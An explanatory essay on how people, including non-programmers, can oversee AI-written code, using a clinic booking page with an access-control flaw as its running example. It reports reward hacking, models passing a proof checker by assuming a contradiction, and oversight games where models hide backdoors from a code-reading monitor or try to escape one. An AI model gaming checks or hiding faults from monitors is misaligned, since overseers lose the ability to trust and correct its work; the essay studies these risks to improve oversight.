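# Human oversight of AI-written software by people who cannot check it

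## What it takes to check AI-written code

Software is made of code, which is text that tells a computer what to do. Users see screens and buttons, but until recently someone, usually the programmer who wrote the code, knew what it said. Now Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The overseer is the person, or a model standing in for them, who must still accept or reject that code. The verification gap is the difference between what the AI produces and what its user can establish to be correct.

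What a human checks depends on how much the tool does alone. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, sort AI coding systems into six levels by what a human still approves. With autocomplete, the programmer approves every suggested line. Further up, the programmer approves a set of changes across several files, or individual risky commands. At L4, a coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code over many steps) works without step-by-step approval, and the human judges only the finished outcome. At L5, the agent starts tasks on its own, and people approve only exceptions and the policies that govern it. The same product can sit at different levels depending on how someone uses it.

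The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for his habit of accepting every change an AI made without reading it, and pasting error messages back in until they went away. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software author Martin Fowler's website, similarly limits the term to telling a model what to build, trying the result and asking for changes, without looking at the code. Jha and colleagues use it more loosely, for any development done mainly through natural-language requests, however much review it includes. The narrow sense is more useful here because it means the overseer can judge the program only by how it behaves when it runs. Karpathy chose not to read the code, but many people who now build software this way are unable to read it.

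### The booking page

Suppose the owner of a small clinic, who cannot program, asks an agent to build an online booking page. Patients log in, pick a time, and can look up their appointment afterwards. The owner books, moves and cancels a few appointments on a laptop and a phone, and every screen works.

The web address of each appointment ends in its number, such as 1042. When a browser requests that address, the server (the computer that holds the clinic's records) sends back the appointment without checking who requested it. A patient who changes 1042 to 1041 in the address bar sees somebody else's name, appointment time and reason for the visit.

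Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference. It is common and has done great damage, according to *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the Australian Cyber Security Centre. In a 2019 breach, a flaw of this kind exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. The broader category, "broken access control", still ranks first on the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of web application risks. CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025* reports that it was found in 3.73% of tested applications. That share may well be an undercount, because automated tools are bad at detecting such flaws.

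The owner can't find the hole by clicking. Imagine a second booking page, identical except that its server does check who is making each request. On both pages, every link a patient sees carries the number of one of that patient's own appointments, so every click sends a request that both servers grant. However long the owner clicks, the two pages respond the same way. The servers respond differently only when someone requests another person's appointment, and no button on either page sends that request.

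### Ways of checking, and what each one misses

The owner checked the program in the most natural way, by running it and looking at the result. This is useful because a visible failure is nearly always real. In *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) point out that running software on chosen inputs and examining the outputs produces few false alarms, if any. But this check can miss bugs in the cases nobody ran, and there can be far too many cases to run them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra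 concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none, at least while the tester treats the mechanism as a black box and sees only its inputs and outputs.

Programmers address this limit with automated tests, which are small programs that run the software and compare its output with the expected output. They rerun these tests after every change. Some test cases come from the requirements, and these should include things the software must not do. Others come from the code. Black and colleagues give the example of a program that must handle up to a million items. Its programmer chose to store 100 or fewer items in one way and larger numbers in another. Somebody who has read the code knows to test it with 99, 100 and 101 items, which the requirements give no reason to try.

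A single test would expose the clinic's flaw. The tester logs in as one patient and requests another patient's appointment, which the software should refuse. CISA recommends this sort of test, with users of different privilege levels. But someone has to think of it, and if the agent also writes the tests, whatever led it to leave out the check may lead it to leave out the test. Statement coverage, the usual measure of thoroughness, would not reveal the problem either. Black and colleagues recommend that tests execute at least 80% of a program's statements, but add that even very high coverage guarantees little. The booking page's tests could execute every statement and still pass, because coverage only counts code that was written, and the check was not.

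Dijkstra's rule has an exception. When the possible inputs are few enough, trying them all does prove the absence of bugs for those inputs, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. A clinic with 300 patients and 2,000 appointments has 600,000 pairs of patient and appointment, which a simple script could try in an afternoon. That would settle whether any current patient can open a stranger's appointment by changing the number. The hard part is knowing that these are the pairs to try. Tools known as fuzzers generate huge numbers of inputs automatically, so nobody has to think of them, but they mostly watch for crashes and other gross misbehaviour, and the clinic's server sends a well-formed page even when it returns the wrong record.

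Reading the code is the traditional answer to what running it leaves out. In most teams an author submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the codebase. One or more colleagues read the changed lines and comment on them, the author revises, and the reviewers accept, reject or wait for another round. Finding defects is only one aim. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also lists spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. In practice, defects may not even be the main thing reviewers talk about. At Microsoft just 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, according to a study cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). (The figure covers comments, so it doesn't tell us what share of defects reviewers caught.)

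A reviewer of the booking page would see a few lines that take the number, fetch the appointment and return it. Each line is correct. An experienced web developer might well notice that nothing checks whether the user is allowed to see that appointment, since this mistake is well known. But many systems check permissions in one central place before a request reaches those lines, and then the lines are fine. The reviewer can't tell from the changed lines alone whether this system does that.

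Static analysis automates part of the reading. A scanner goes through the code without running it and looks for known bad patterns, such as places where an attacker could slip commands into a database query. It can handle very large programs and run every night, but it raises false alarms. Black and colleagues list access control among the things scanners find hard. Who may see which record depends on the clinic, so no general pattern of bad code captures it. CISA similarly says that no simple library or security function can prevent access control flaws, because each use case is unique. Tools that probe a running website can sometimes find these flaws, but may need special configuration and custom rules.

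The most demanding check is proof, which means reasoning from the structure of the program to a conclusion about every possible input. This was Dijkstra's own alternative to 10,000 years of testing. Brucker (2016) wrote in *Dijkstra's Aircraft* that full proof was often too expensive, though people had already verified complete operating-system kernels, the core programs that control a computer. A proof also needs a specification, a statement of what the program must and must not do. For the clinic, the specification would include the rule that a patient can open only appointments in their own name. The owner knows this rule and would have agreed to it at once, but nobody asked. If the agent had produced a formal version of the rule with a proof attached, the owner could not have told whether the symbols stated the rule.

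### No skill, no time, no context

The clinic owner lacks the skill to check the code. More time with it would not help, and a clear explanation of each change would help only if the owner could tell whether it was true. *Vibe Coding* warns that users may never see the errors in vibe-coded software. It advises using the method only for disposable programs whose few users understand the risks, which rules out a booking page that holds patients' records.

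A professional engineer may have the skill to check code but not the time. Even before AI, reviewing was demanding work limited by people's attention, and the size and spread of a change affected how many defects reviewers found, according to research summarised in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Agents now produce changes quickly, but people read no faster than before. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of code threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes anything experts can't understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what its model Claude generates. These statements come from people inside AI companies, who adopt new tools early, so they are weak evidence about ordinary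 software teams, though they do show that expertise alone doesn't keep people reading the code.

A reviewer with enough skill and time also needs to know the system and what the change was for. A change can break parts of a program outside the changed lines, and it can work without errors but do something other than what was requested. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* treats both as persistent difficulties of review. For example, a skilled reviewer who doesn't know the clinic might notice that the booking page's server returns any appointment to anyone. The reviewer can't tell whether this is a bug without knowing what the clinic wanted, because it may be correct if only the receptionist can reach the page.

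Reviewers used to get some of this context from the author, who had presumably thought about the change and could answer questions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that the code alone no longer shows whether a person worked on it, understands it or will take responsibility for it. The colleague who submitted an AI-written pull request may know no more about it than the reviewer does.

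These lacks call for different kinds of help. A tool that points to the riskiest fifty lines in a large change helps the busy engineer a great deal but is nearly useless to the clinic owner. An outside expert supplies skill and time but still has to ask the owner who is allowed to see what.

### Scalable oversight and the clinic owner

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, met this difficulty in training. Dario Amodei and colleagues described it as the problem of "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using the example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot should be judged by how happy the user would be with the office after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the trainers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible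 on the floor. A robot trained on visible dirt can score well by hiding the mess under a rug. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. The remedy the paper discusses most is to combine a few careful judgements with many quick ones, and to have the system learn when the quick ones can be trusted.

The overseer in that example could judge any one office properly but is short of time. Later definitions focused more on a shortage of skill. Bodkin and colleagues quote one from 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both problems, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex work, and gives complex code as an example of the second. Missing context doesn't clearly fit either problem, since both seem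 to involve an overseer who knows what they wanted.

These human judgements usually enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They fit the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a rater will pick. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the modelled chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, because raters only have to recognise one.

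Raters who compare programs only by using them may not be able to tell which has the better code. Suppose they click through two booking pages that differ only in whether the server checks who is making a request. Their choices split evenly, the pages get equal fitted scores, and training does not encourage the check. If the page without the check also has a nicer calendar, raters will prefer it, and training will reinforce whatever produced it.

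The clinic owner is in roughly the same position as the rater, judging the software by whether every screen works much as the rater judges by whether any dirt is visible. The proposed remedies, which look relevant to both, include recursive reward modelling, which trains AI helpers to assist people in evaluating harder work, and debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge who could not settle the matter alone. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

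The biggest difference between the owner and a rater is what happens after the judgement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents scalable oversight in the usual way, as the problem of providing accurate training supervision. If many raters miss the same flaw, the model can learn to repeat it for everyone who uses it later. The owner's decision to publish only determines whether one page goes live, unless the agent's maker trains on which results customers keep. So a finding that people overlook some class of flaw applies directly to the owner, while a finding about models trained on such people's ratings matters to the owner only through its bearing on how the agent behaves.

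The division isn't strict, because some oversight methods work after training. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have several weaker overseers score each action an agent proposes, and hold the agent to a cautious default when their combined concern outweighs the action's apparent value. On a modified coding benchmark, this method restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to misbehave.

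The owner can also wait for problems to appear, which is sensible for much software. If the page double-books a slot, the owner finds out when both patients arrive. Waiting does not work for the flaw in the example, which lets a stranger read a patient's appointment, because the patient notices nothing and the stranger has no particular reason to tell the clinic. CISA advises organisations to log tampering attempts and raise alerts on them, but the owner would have to know to ask for that.

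The owner can also hire a tester, who would probably find the security hole within an hour by using two patient accounts. CISA accepts that some organisations may lack the technical or financial means for such testing, and suggests using a trusted outside firm. Some people are able to check a booking page, whereas in the hardest version of the alignment problem the work exceeds what any human can judge. But the owner would first have to suspect that the page needs checking even though every screen works.

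## Theory: why checking falls behind as the work grows

People often assume that work is easier to check than to produce. A sudoku that takes half an hour to solve takes a minute to check. RLHF depends on this assumption, because raters only have to recognise a good answer. If the assumption held for software in general, an overseer could keep up with a far stronger coding agent.

Some evidence from code supports this. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to prove that certain AI-written programs had security vulnerabilities. When the models that had written 89 of these programs were asked to review them for security, they recognised 70 as vulnerable, so they could often see in review what they had failed to avoid while writing. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompt specified what kind of flaw to look for, and a model that called every program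 vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89.

### One failing input

The assumption works best when the program is wrong, because a single input on which it fails is a short disproof. For the clinic's booking page, that input is a request for another patient's appointment. Finding it takes some skill, but the clinic owner can then confirm the failure in a minute without reading any code.

In general, there is no such short proof that a program is correct. A single input that the program handles wrongly is enough to prove it incorrect, but proving it correct means showing that it handles every possible input correctly. Some programs do have short proofs of correctness, but no method finds one for every correct program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can even tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A formal proof also covers only what it states. In *AlgoVeri*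 (2026), some models got code past a proof checker by assuming a contradiction or by writing a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

Even the short disproof works only for an overseer who knows what S(x) is. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) reports that students who lacked the relevant knowledge could not detect errors in AI output, and that these errors stayed in the code until something broke.

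Passing tests are some evidence that a program works. Suppose a program fails on one input in 1,000, and a tester picks inputs at random. The chance that n tests all pass is 0.999^n, which is 90% for 100 tests, 37% for 1,000 and 5% for about 3,000. So 3,000 passes are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but they can't show that it is zero. They are also evidence only for inputs like the ones the tester picked. The clinic owner's clicks never request somebody else's appointment, so 3,000 of them would all pass without testing that case.

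### Patches that pass the tests

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, compares automated tests with expert judgement. The tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. As Epoch AI explains, the grader then runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

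METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. Most of the AI patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgements were either noisy or stricter than the original ones. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

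Only part of that gap is about correctness. Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, even though they passed the tests. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may well be different for current models.

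Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests look for a function with a specific name. A correct solution didn't need to use that name, so many valid solutions failed. METR found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 issues, but it hadn't chosen those issues at random, so it's hard to say how common this is.

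Reviewers seem to take into account that tests can miss problems. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, respondents were less willing to accept AI revisions than human ones when both had passed the automated checks. The difference was largest where correctness depended on things those checks may not expose, such as hidden side effects.

### How missed flaws add up

Human reviewers also miss flaws, and the risk that one gets through grows with the size of the program. Suppose each part of a program has a 2% chance of containing a flaw, and the reviewer misses half of all flaws. Each part then has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the reviewer misses. With n parts, the chance that at least one flaw gets through is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% for 10 parts and 63% for 100. To keep the risk at 10% for the 100-part program, the reviewer could miss only about 5% of flaws.

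This calculation assumes independence, meaning that a flaw or a miss in one part makes flaws and misses elsewhere neither more nor less likely. In practice, neither flaws nor reviewers' misses are independent. The table shows what the 63% becomes under some other assumptions.

| Assumption, for 100 parts | Chance that at least one flaw gets through |
| --- | --- |
| Flaws and misses are independent | 63% |
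| A second reviewer also misses half, independently of the first | 39% |
| A second reviewer misses exactly what the first one missed | 63% |
| A single reviewer gets tired and misses 80% | 80% |
| Either every part has a flaw or none does, and the reviewer sees all of them or none | 1% |

The average number of missed flaws is one in both the first and last rows. In the last row, flaws get past review less often, but when they do, all 100 parts are flawed. For example, an agent that misunderstands who may see an appointment could repeat the mistake on every page it writes. If we know only that each part has a 1% chance of carrying a flaw past review, the chance that at least one flaw gets through could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

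Some flaws arise because two parts make different assumptions about each other, even if neither part is flawed on its own. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts. A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts have 45 and 100 parts have 4,950. If each pair had a one in 10,000 chance of an undetected clash, the chance of at least one clash would be under half a percent for 10 parts and 39% for 100.

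*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes failures of roughly this kind in AI-assisted projects. In one, the server and the user-facing part of the program had become inconsistent with each other. In another, a fix silently disabled the checks on user input. Demonstrations still worked despite these failures, and only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught them.

AI-written changes tend to be larger. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studied a year of code changes inside a large technology company. The median AI-generated C++ change touched 89 lines, compared with 33 for human-written ones. Reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections to the AI-generated changes that the author had to resolve before merging. That figure doesn't adjust for size, so the extra length alone could explain it.

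In the same study, however, the company's engineers reverted AI-generated changes only about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Review and automated checks there seem to have kept up, at least with flaws serious enough to force a rollback.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 open-source repositories after it was merged. They found that agent-written code needed corrective maintenance, such as bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate than human code. Agent-written code also needed more maintenance in projects that merged a larger share of changes without review, roughly 6% more for every 10 percentage points. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that skipping review caused the extra maintenance.

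### Why length understates the work

The calculation above uses the same miss rate for the reviewer whoever wrote the code. Spinellis's *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* gives reasons to expect a higher rate for AI-written code, drawn from cognitive psychology and from how language models work.

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Diomidis Spinellis calls this a control gate. Somebody reviewing an AI-written change that has passed its tests has no such gate, so they can approve it in the mistaken belief that they understand it. They have to judge their own understanding, which people tend to do badly. In one study, students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as a sewing machine or a can opener. Spinellis suggests that the same could happen with algorithms and designs. He also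 expects junior programmers to be more at risk, since judging a piece of work takes much the same skills as doing it.

Reviewers of human-written code did not write it either, so the gate applied only to the author. Reviewers can no longer assume that the author understands the code.

Spinellis's other main point is that a language model produces likely text, so its code looks plausible even when it is faulty, which makes the faults harder to notice. (Clear names and tidy comments used to be weak evidence of care because they took a human author some effort. A model produces them whether or not the code works.) He adds that people tend to check less when an automated system gives them a recommendation. For example, one participant in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* described skipping a careful review because a summary was confidently worded.

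Spinellis reasons from general psychology and doesn't measure code reviewers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to doing so, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed it to a human or an AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. The complexity result fits the worry that people overestimate their grasp of difficult code, while the label result doesn't support the idea that they check less carefully merely because they think an AI wrote it.

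### Overseers weaker than the system they oversee

The overseer can also fall behind because the system doing the work becomes more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", who tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", who tries to get away with it. They had AI models play both roles and used the results to give each model a chess-style Elo rating for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). That is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the Guard is 400 points behind.

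Next they asked how these ratings depend on general capability, which they measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In their model, a player's rating stays flat until the player is capable enough to play the game at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra capability no longer helps. Oversight gets easier as both players improve if the Guards' ratings rise faster with general capability than the Houdinis' do, and harder if they rise more slowly.

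The researchers tried four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge listens to two debaters and decides which is right. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. The fourth game, Backdoor Code, is the closest to software review. In it, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a working program. The Houdini wins if the altered program passes the original tests, gives a wrong output on an input the Houdini has chosen, and does not look suspicious to a Guard who reads the code.

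In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis' ratings rose steeply with general capability, while the Guards' ratings barely rose. More capable Houdinis won more because they wrote working backdoors more often. They were no better at hiding a backdoor from the Guard.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to study nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on. Every link has to hold, so three links that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall success rate of only 51%. Adding links makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail. With the best number of links, and a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general capability, the projected success rates were:

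| Game | Projected oversight success |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four numbers also hold only if the lines continue straight. In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis won no more than about half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% depends heavily on extending the trend.

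I would not apply any of the four percentages to ordinary code review, though the point about slopes should carry over. The overseers in the games were models rather than people, and the Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to. Engels and colleagues say that their backdoors were often obvious to humans, while real attacks can be spread across several files. The clinic's agent left out a check, presumably without trying to hide anything, which is a different problem from an opponent that picks its hiding place with the overseer in mind.

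### Verification as the scarce input

Suppose an agent writes a change for $2 and an engineer who earns $100 an hour spends an hour reviewing it. Making the agent free would only cut the total cost from $102 to $100. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the whole economy around this imbalance. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, growth will depend on how much of that work people can afford to verify.

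Each task in their model has two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and available knowledge grow. The cost to verify it is w × t / S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome is known, and S is the expert's experience. For an error that stops the code from compiling, t is a few milliseconds, and for an investment it can be years. The whole wait counts as a cost because somebody is responsible for the outcome in the meantime. Experience helps experts judge without waiting, but if wages rise faster than experience, the best-qualified checkers are the most expensive per task.

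A firm will automate a task when that costs less than paying a person, and will verify the result only if it can afford to. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms have a reason to automate these tasks without checking the results, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the harm. The booking page fits this description because a tester costs money, the flaw may never come to light, and the patients suffer most of the damage.

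The authors expect this zone to grow because computing power keeps expanding while human time doesn't, and because they think automation will remove the junior work through which people learn to check things. Murray's article for MIT Sloan, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, quotes Catalini comparing unverified work to "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes".

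The widening gap in this theoretical model follows largely from its assumption that human time limits verification. AI reviewers might remove that limit. Catalini and colleagues reply that a checker which shares the producer's blind spots creates false confidence, because more work appears verified while the same errors get through. In the table of missed flaws, a second reviewer with different blind spots cuts the risk to 39%, while one with the same blind spots leaves it at 63%. How much the blind spots overlap has to be measured. In *Broken by Default*, the models recognised 79% of their own vulnerable programs, so the overlap was far from complete.

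The authors also accept that some work is easy to check no matter how hard it was to produce. Their examples are predicting how a protein folds and finding a mathematical proof.

### Lowering the cost of checking

Programmers have some control over how hard their software is to check. The program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs. If its programmers group the parts into ten modules of ten, and let the modules affect each other only through narrow, well-defined connections, there are 450 pairs of parts inside the modules and 45 pairs of modules to check. The total is 495, a tenth of the original number.

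The clinic could use the same idea. Its database could block access to any appointment that doesn't belong to the logged-in patient. A page that lacked the check would then do no harm, and a reviewer could concentrate on one rule instead of searching every page for a missing check. Somebody would still have to make sure that no part of the program bypasses the rule.

Another common remedy is to keep changes small. Reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues emphasized limited change size more for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. *The effects of change-decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) notes that earlier qualitative studies had hinted that changes are easier to review when divided along logical lines. But splitting 100 parts into ten changes of ten does not reduce the 63% risk unless reviewers also miss fewer flaws in each part. The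 experiment with 385 developers gives some reason to think they would, since people accepted fewer incorrect revisions when the code was simpler. Splitting also makes a clash between two parts harder to see when they arrive in separate changes.

Better tools could make the largest difference. If a tool caught 80% of the flaws that the reviewer missed, the risk for 100 parts would fall from 63% to 18%. Tools can also direct reviewers' attention by flagging the changes most likely to fail silently, as *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* suggests. The tools may be improving along with the models that write the code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says that flaws in coding benchmarks are easier to detect now than a short time ago.

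Most of this helps professionals, but the clinic owner can't tell whether the agent put the rule in the database. A tool that searched for failing inputs would be more useful to the owner, who could try any it found. If it found none, though, the owner would have to decide how much to trust the search.

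## Theory: training AI helpers to evaluate AI work

A tool that searches for failing inputs would itself be an AI system, so people would have to train it and test how well it works. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes doing this in stages, with each AI system helping people to judge the next. The method, called recursive reward modelling, is meant for work that people cannot evaluate unaided, such as machine code or a corporate network.

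The first stage uses the reward modelling from RLHF to train an agent, A1, on work that people can judge on their own. In the second stage, people judge harder work with A1's help. A1 might summarise a long document, look up background or solve a small part of the problem that the person gives it. Developers train a new reward model on these assisted judgements and use it to train A2. A2 then helps people evaluate the work of A3, and so on. People give the feedback at every stage, but they do a smaller share of the evaluation work each time.

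Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to write fantasy novels. To judge a novel properly, a person has to read all of it, which is slow and expensive when training needs many judgements. So AI helpers summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess how the prose flows. Each helper covers one aspect of the book and writes far less than a novel. Most educated people could do these tasks themselves, so they can also judge whether a helper has done one well.

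### What has to be true for this to work

The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. If the clinic owner asks an agent whether the booking page is safe, checking a "yes" takes as much work as finding the answer. They reply that the user can ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. For software, that works much better when the answer is "no", because a single failing request proves the page is unsafe, while there is usually no short proof that a page is safe.

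Leike and colleagues also describe the method in logical terms. In plain reward modelling, the agent proposes some work x and the person checks a condition φ(x). With one layer of helpers, the question becomes whether there is an x such that φ(x, y) holds for every y. For the clinic, x is a booking page, y is a possible request, and φ(x, y) means the page handles the request properly. The owner can judge any single pair, so the helper's job is to find the y most likely to fail. Each further layer adds another "there is" or "for every". Mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about in this form, which Leike and colleagues take as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy holds only if the helper finds a failing y whenever one exists.

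The evaluation must also split into parts that people can judge, and the parts must cover everything that matters. If no helper checks some aspect of the work, the next agent may handle that aspect in any way at all. For example, a novel-writing agent whose helpers never check for copied passages could learn to plagiarize. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another points out what the division omits. This would still miss anything that neither agent thought of.

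Finally, the helpers' mistakes must not grow from one stage to the next. If they stay small, one can argue that every agent in the chain is sound, as in a proof by induction, because people can judge A1 directly and each sound agent helps them train a sound successor. Leike and colleagues left open whether the mistakes stay small, and warned readers not to treat their proposal as a plan that achieves alignment.

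### Three helpers for the booking page

Suppose the clinic owner has three helpers. One reads the code and lists who can reach each record. Another logs in as a made-up patient and requests other people's records. The third tells the owner in plain words that any patient can open any appointment, and gives an address to type to see this happen. The owner types it and sees a stranger's name, which is enough to convince them.

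The owner could not have trained these helpers, but a company could by building a few thousand small websites, putting known holes in some of them, and rewarding the tester for finding the holes.

The owner still has to supply the rules. The list might show that the receptionist and the accountant can both open every appointment, but only the owner knows that the accountant should see the bills and not the reasons for the visits. The list turns the missing context described earlier into a question the owner can answer.

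The owner also has to judge whether the helpers cover enough. All three check only what people can request from the server. If the page also emails reminders that state the reason for the visit, and a family shares one email address, none of the helpers would point out that relatives could read that reason.

The hardest judgement is how far to trust a tester that finds nothing. The owner has to rely on the tester's record, such as how many of the planted holes it found in training, and on the page being tested being similar to the pages it trained on.

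### Ten reports that are each 95% reliable

Suppose the owner relies on ten such reports, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of at least one error, which is high for a check meant to be conclusive. A wrong report doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, though, since a false alarm may only waste some time.

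The owner can fix this by putting each yes-or-no question to three helpers and going with the majority, which is right 99.3% of the time. All ten answers are then right 93% of the time. This works only if the three helpers make different mistakes. The table shows the chance that all ten answers are right when none, half or all of a helper's errors are shared by every other helper.

| Helpers per question | No errors shared | Half shared | All shared |
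| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 78% | 60% |
| Any larger number | Over 99% | 78% | 60% |

If half the errors are shared, every helper gives the same wrong answer to 2.5% of the questions. Adding helpers to the vote can't correct those answers, so the chance of getting all ten questions right never rises above 0.975^10, or about 78%.

When errors are mostly independent, voting can greatly reduce them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes just over a million moves with twenty disks. Each call to a model handled a single move, and the system repeated the call until one answer led all others by k votes. The run finished without an error. If each vote is right with probability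 p, and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). When p is 99%, a lead of three votes gives a 36% chance of getting a million moves right, and a lead of four gives 99%.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance how to divide it into steps. The method also needs the right answer at each step to be more likely than any wrong one, so voting can't fix a step that the model does unreliably. *LEAD* (2026) describes a test on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which the model's reliability on a single move still limited accuracy, even with 32 votes at every step.

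Errors on sub-problems also don't always make the final answer wrong. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), such errors often carried over, but the step that merged the partial answers sometimes recovered from them.

### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a given false claim is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). For error rates of 10% and 5%, that is 0.5% if the errors are independent, but 5% if the worse checker makes every error the better one makes.

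They tested 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims and read the models' judgements from their internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With the error rates above, those correlations would give joint errors of about 2.9% and 2.2%. In the actual data, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families, so mixing families made little difference. With a different way of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

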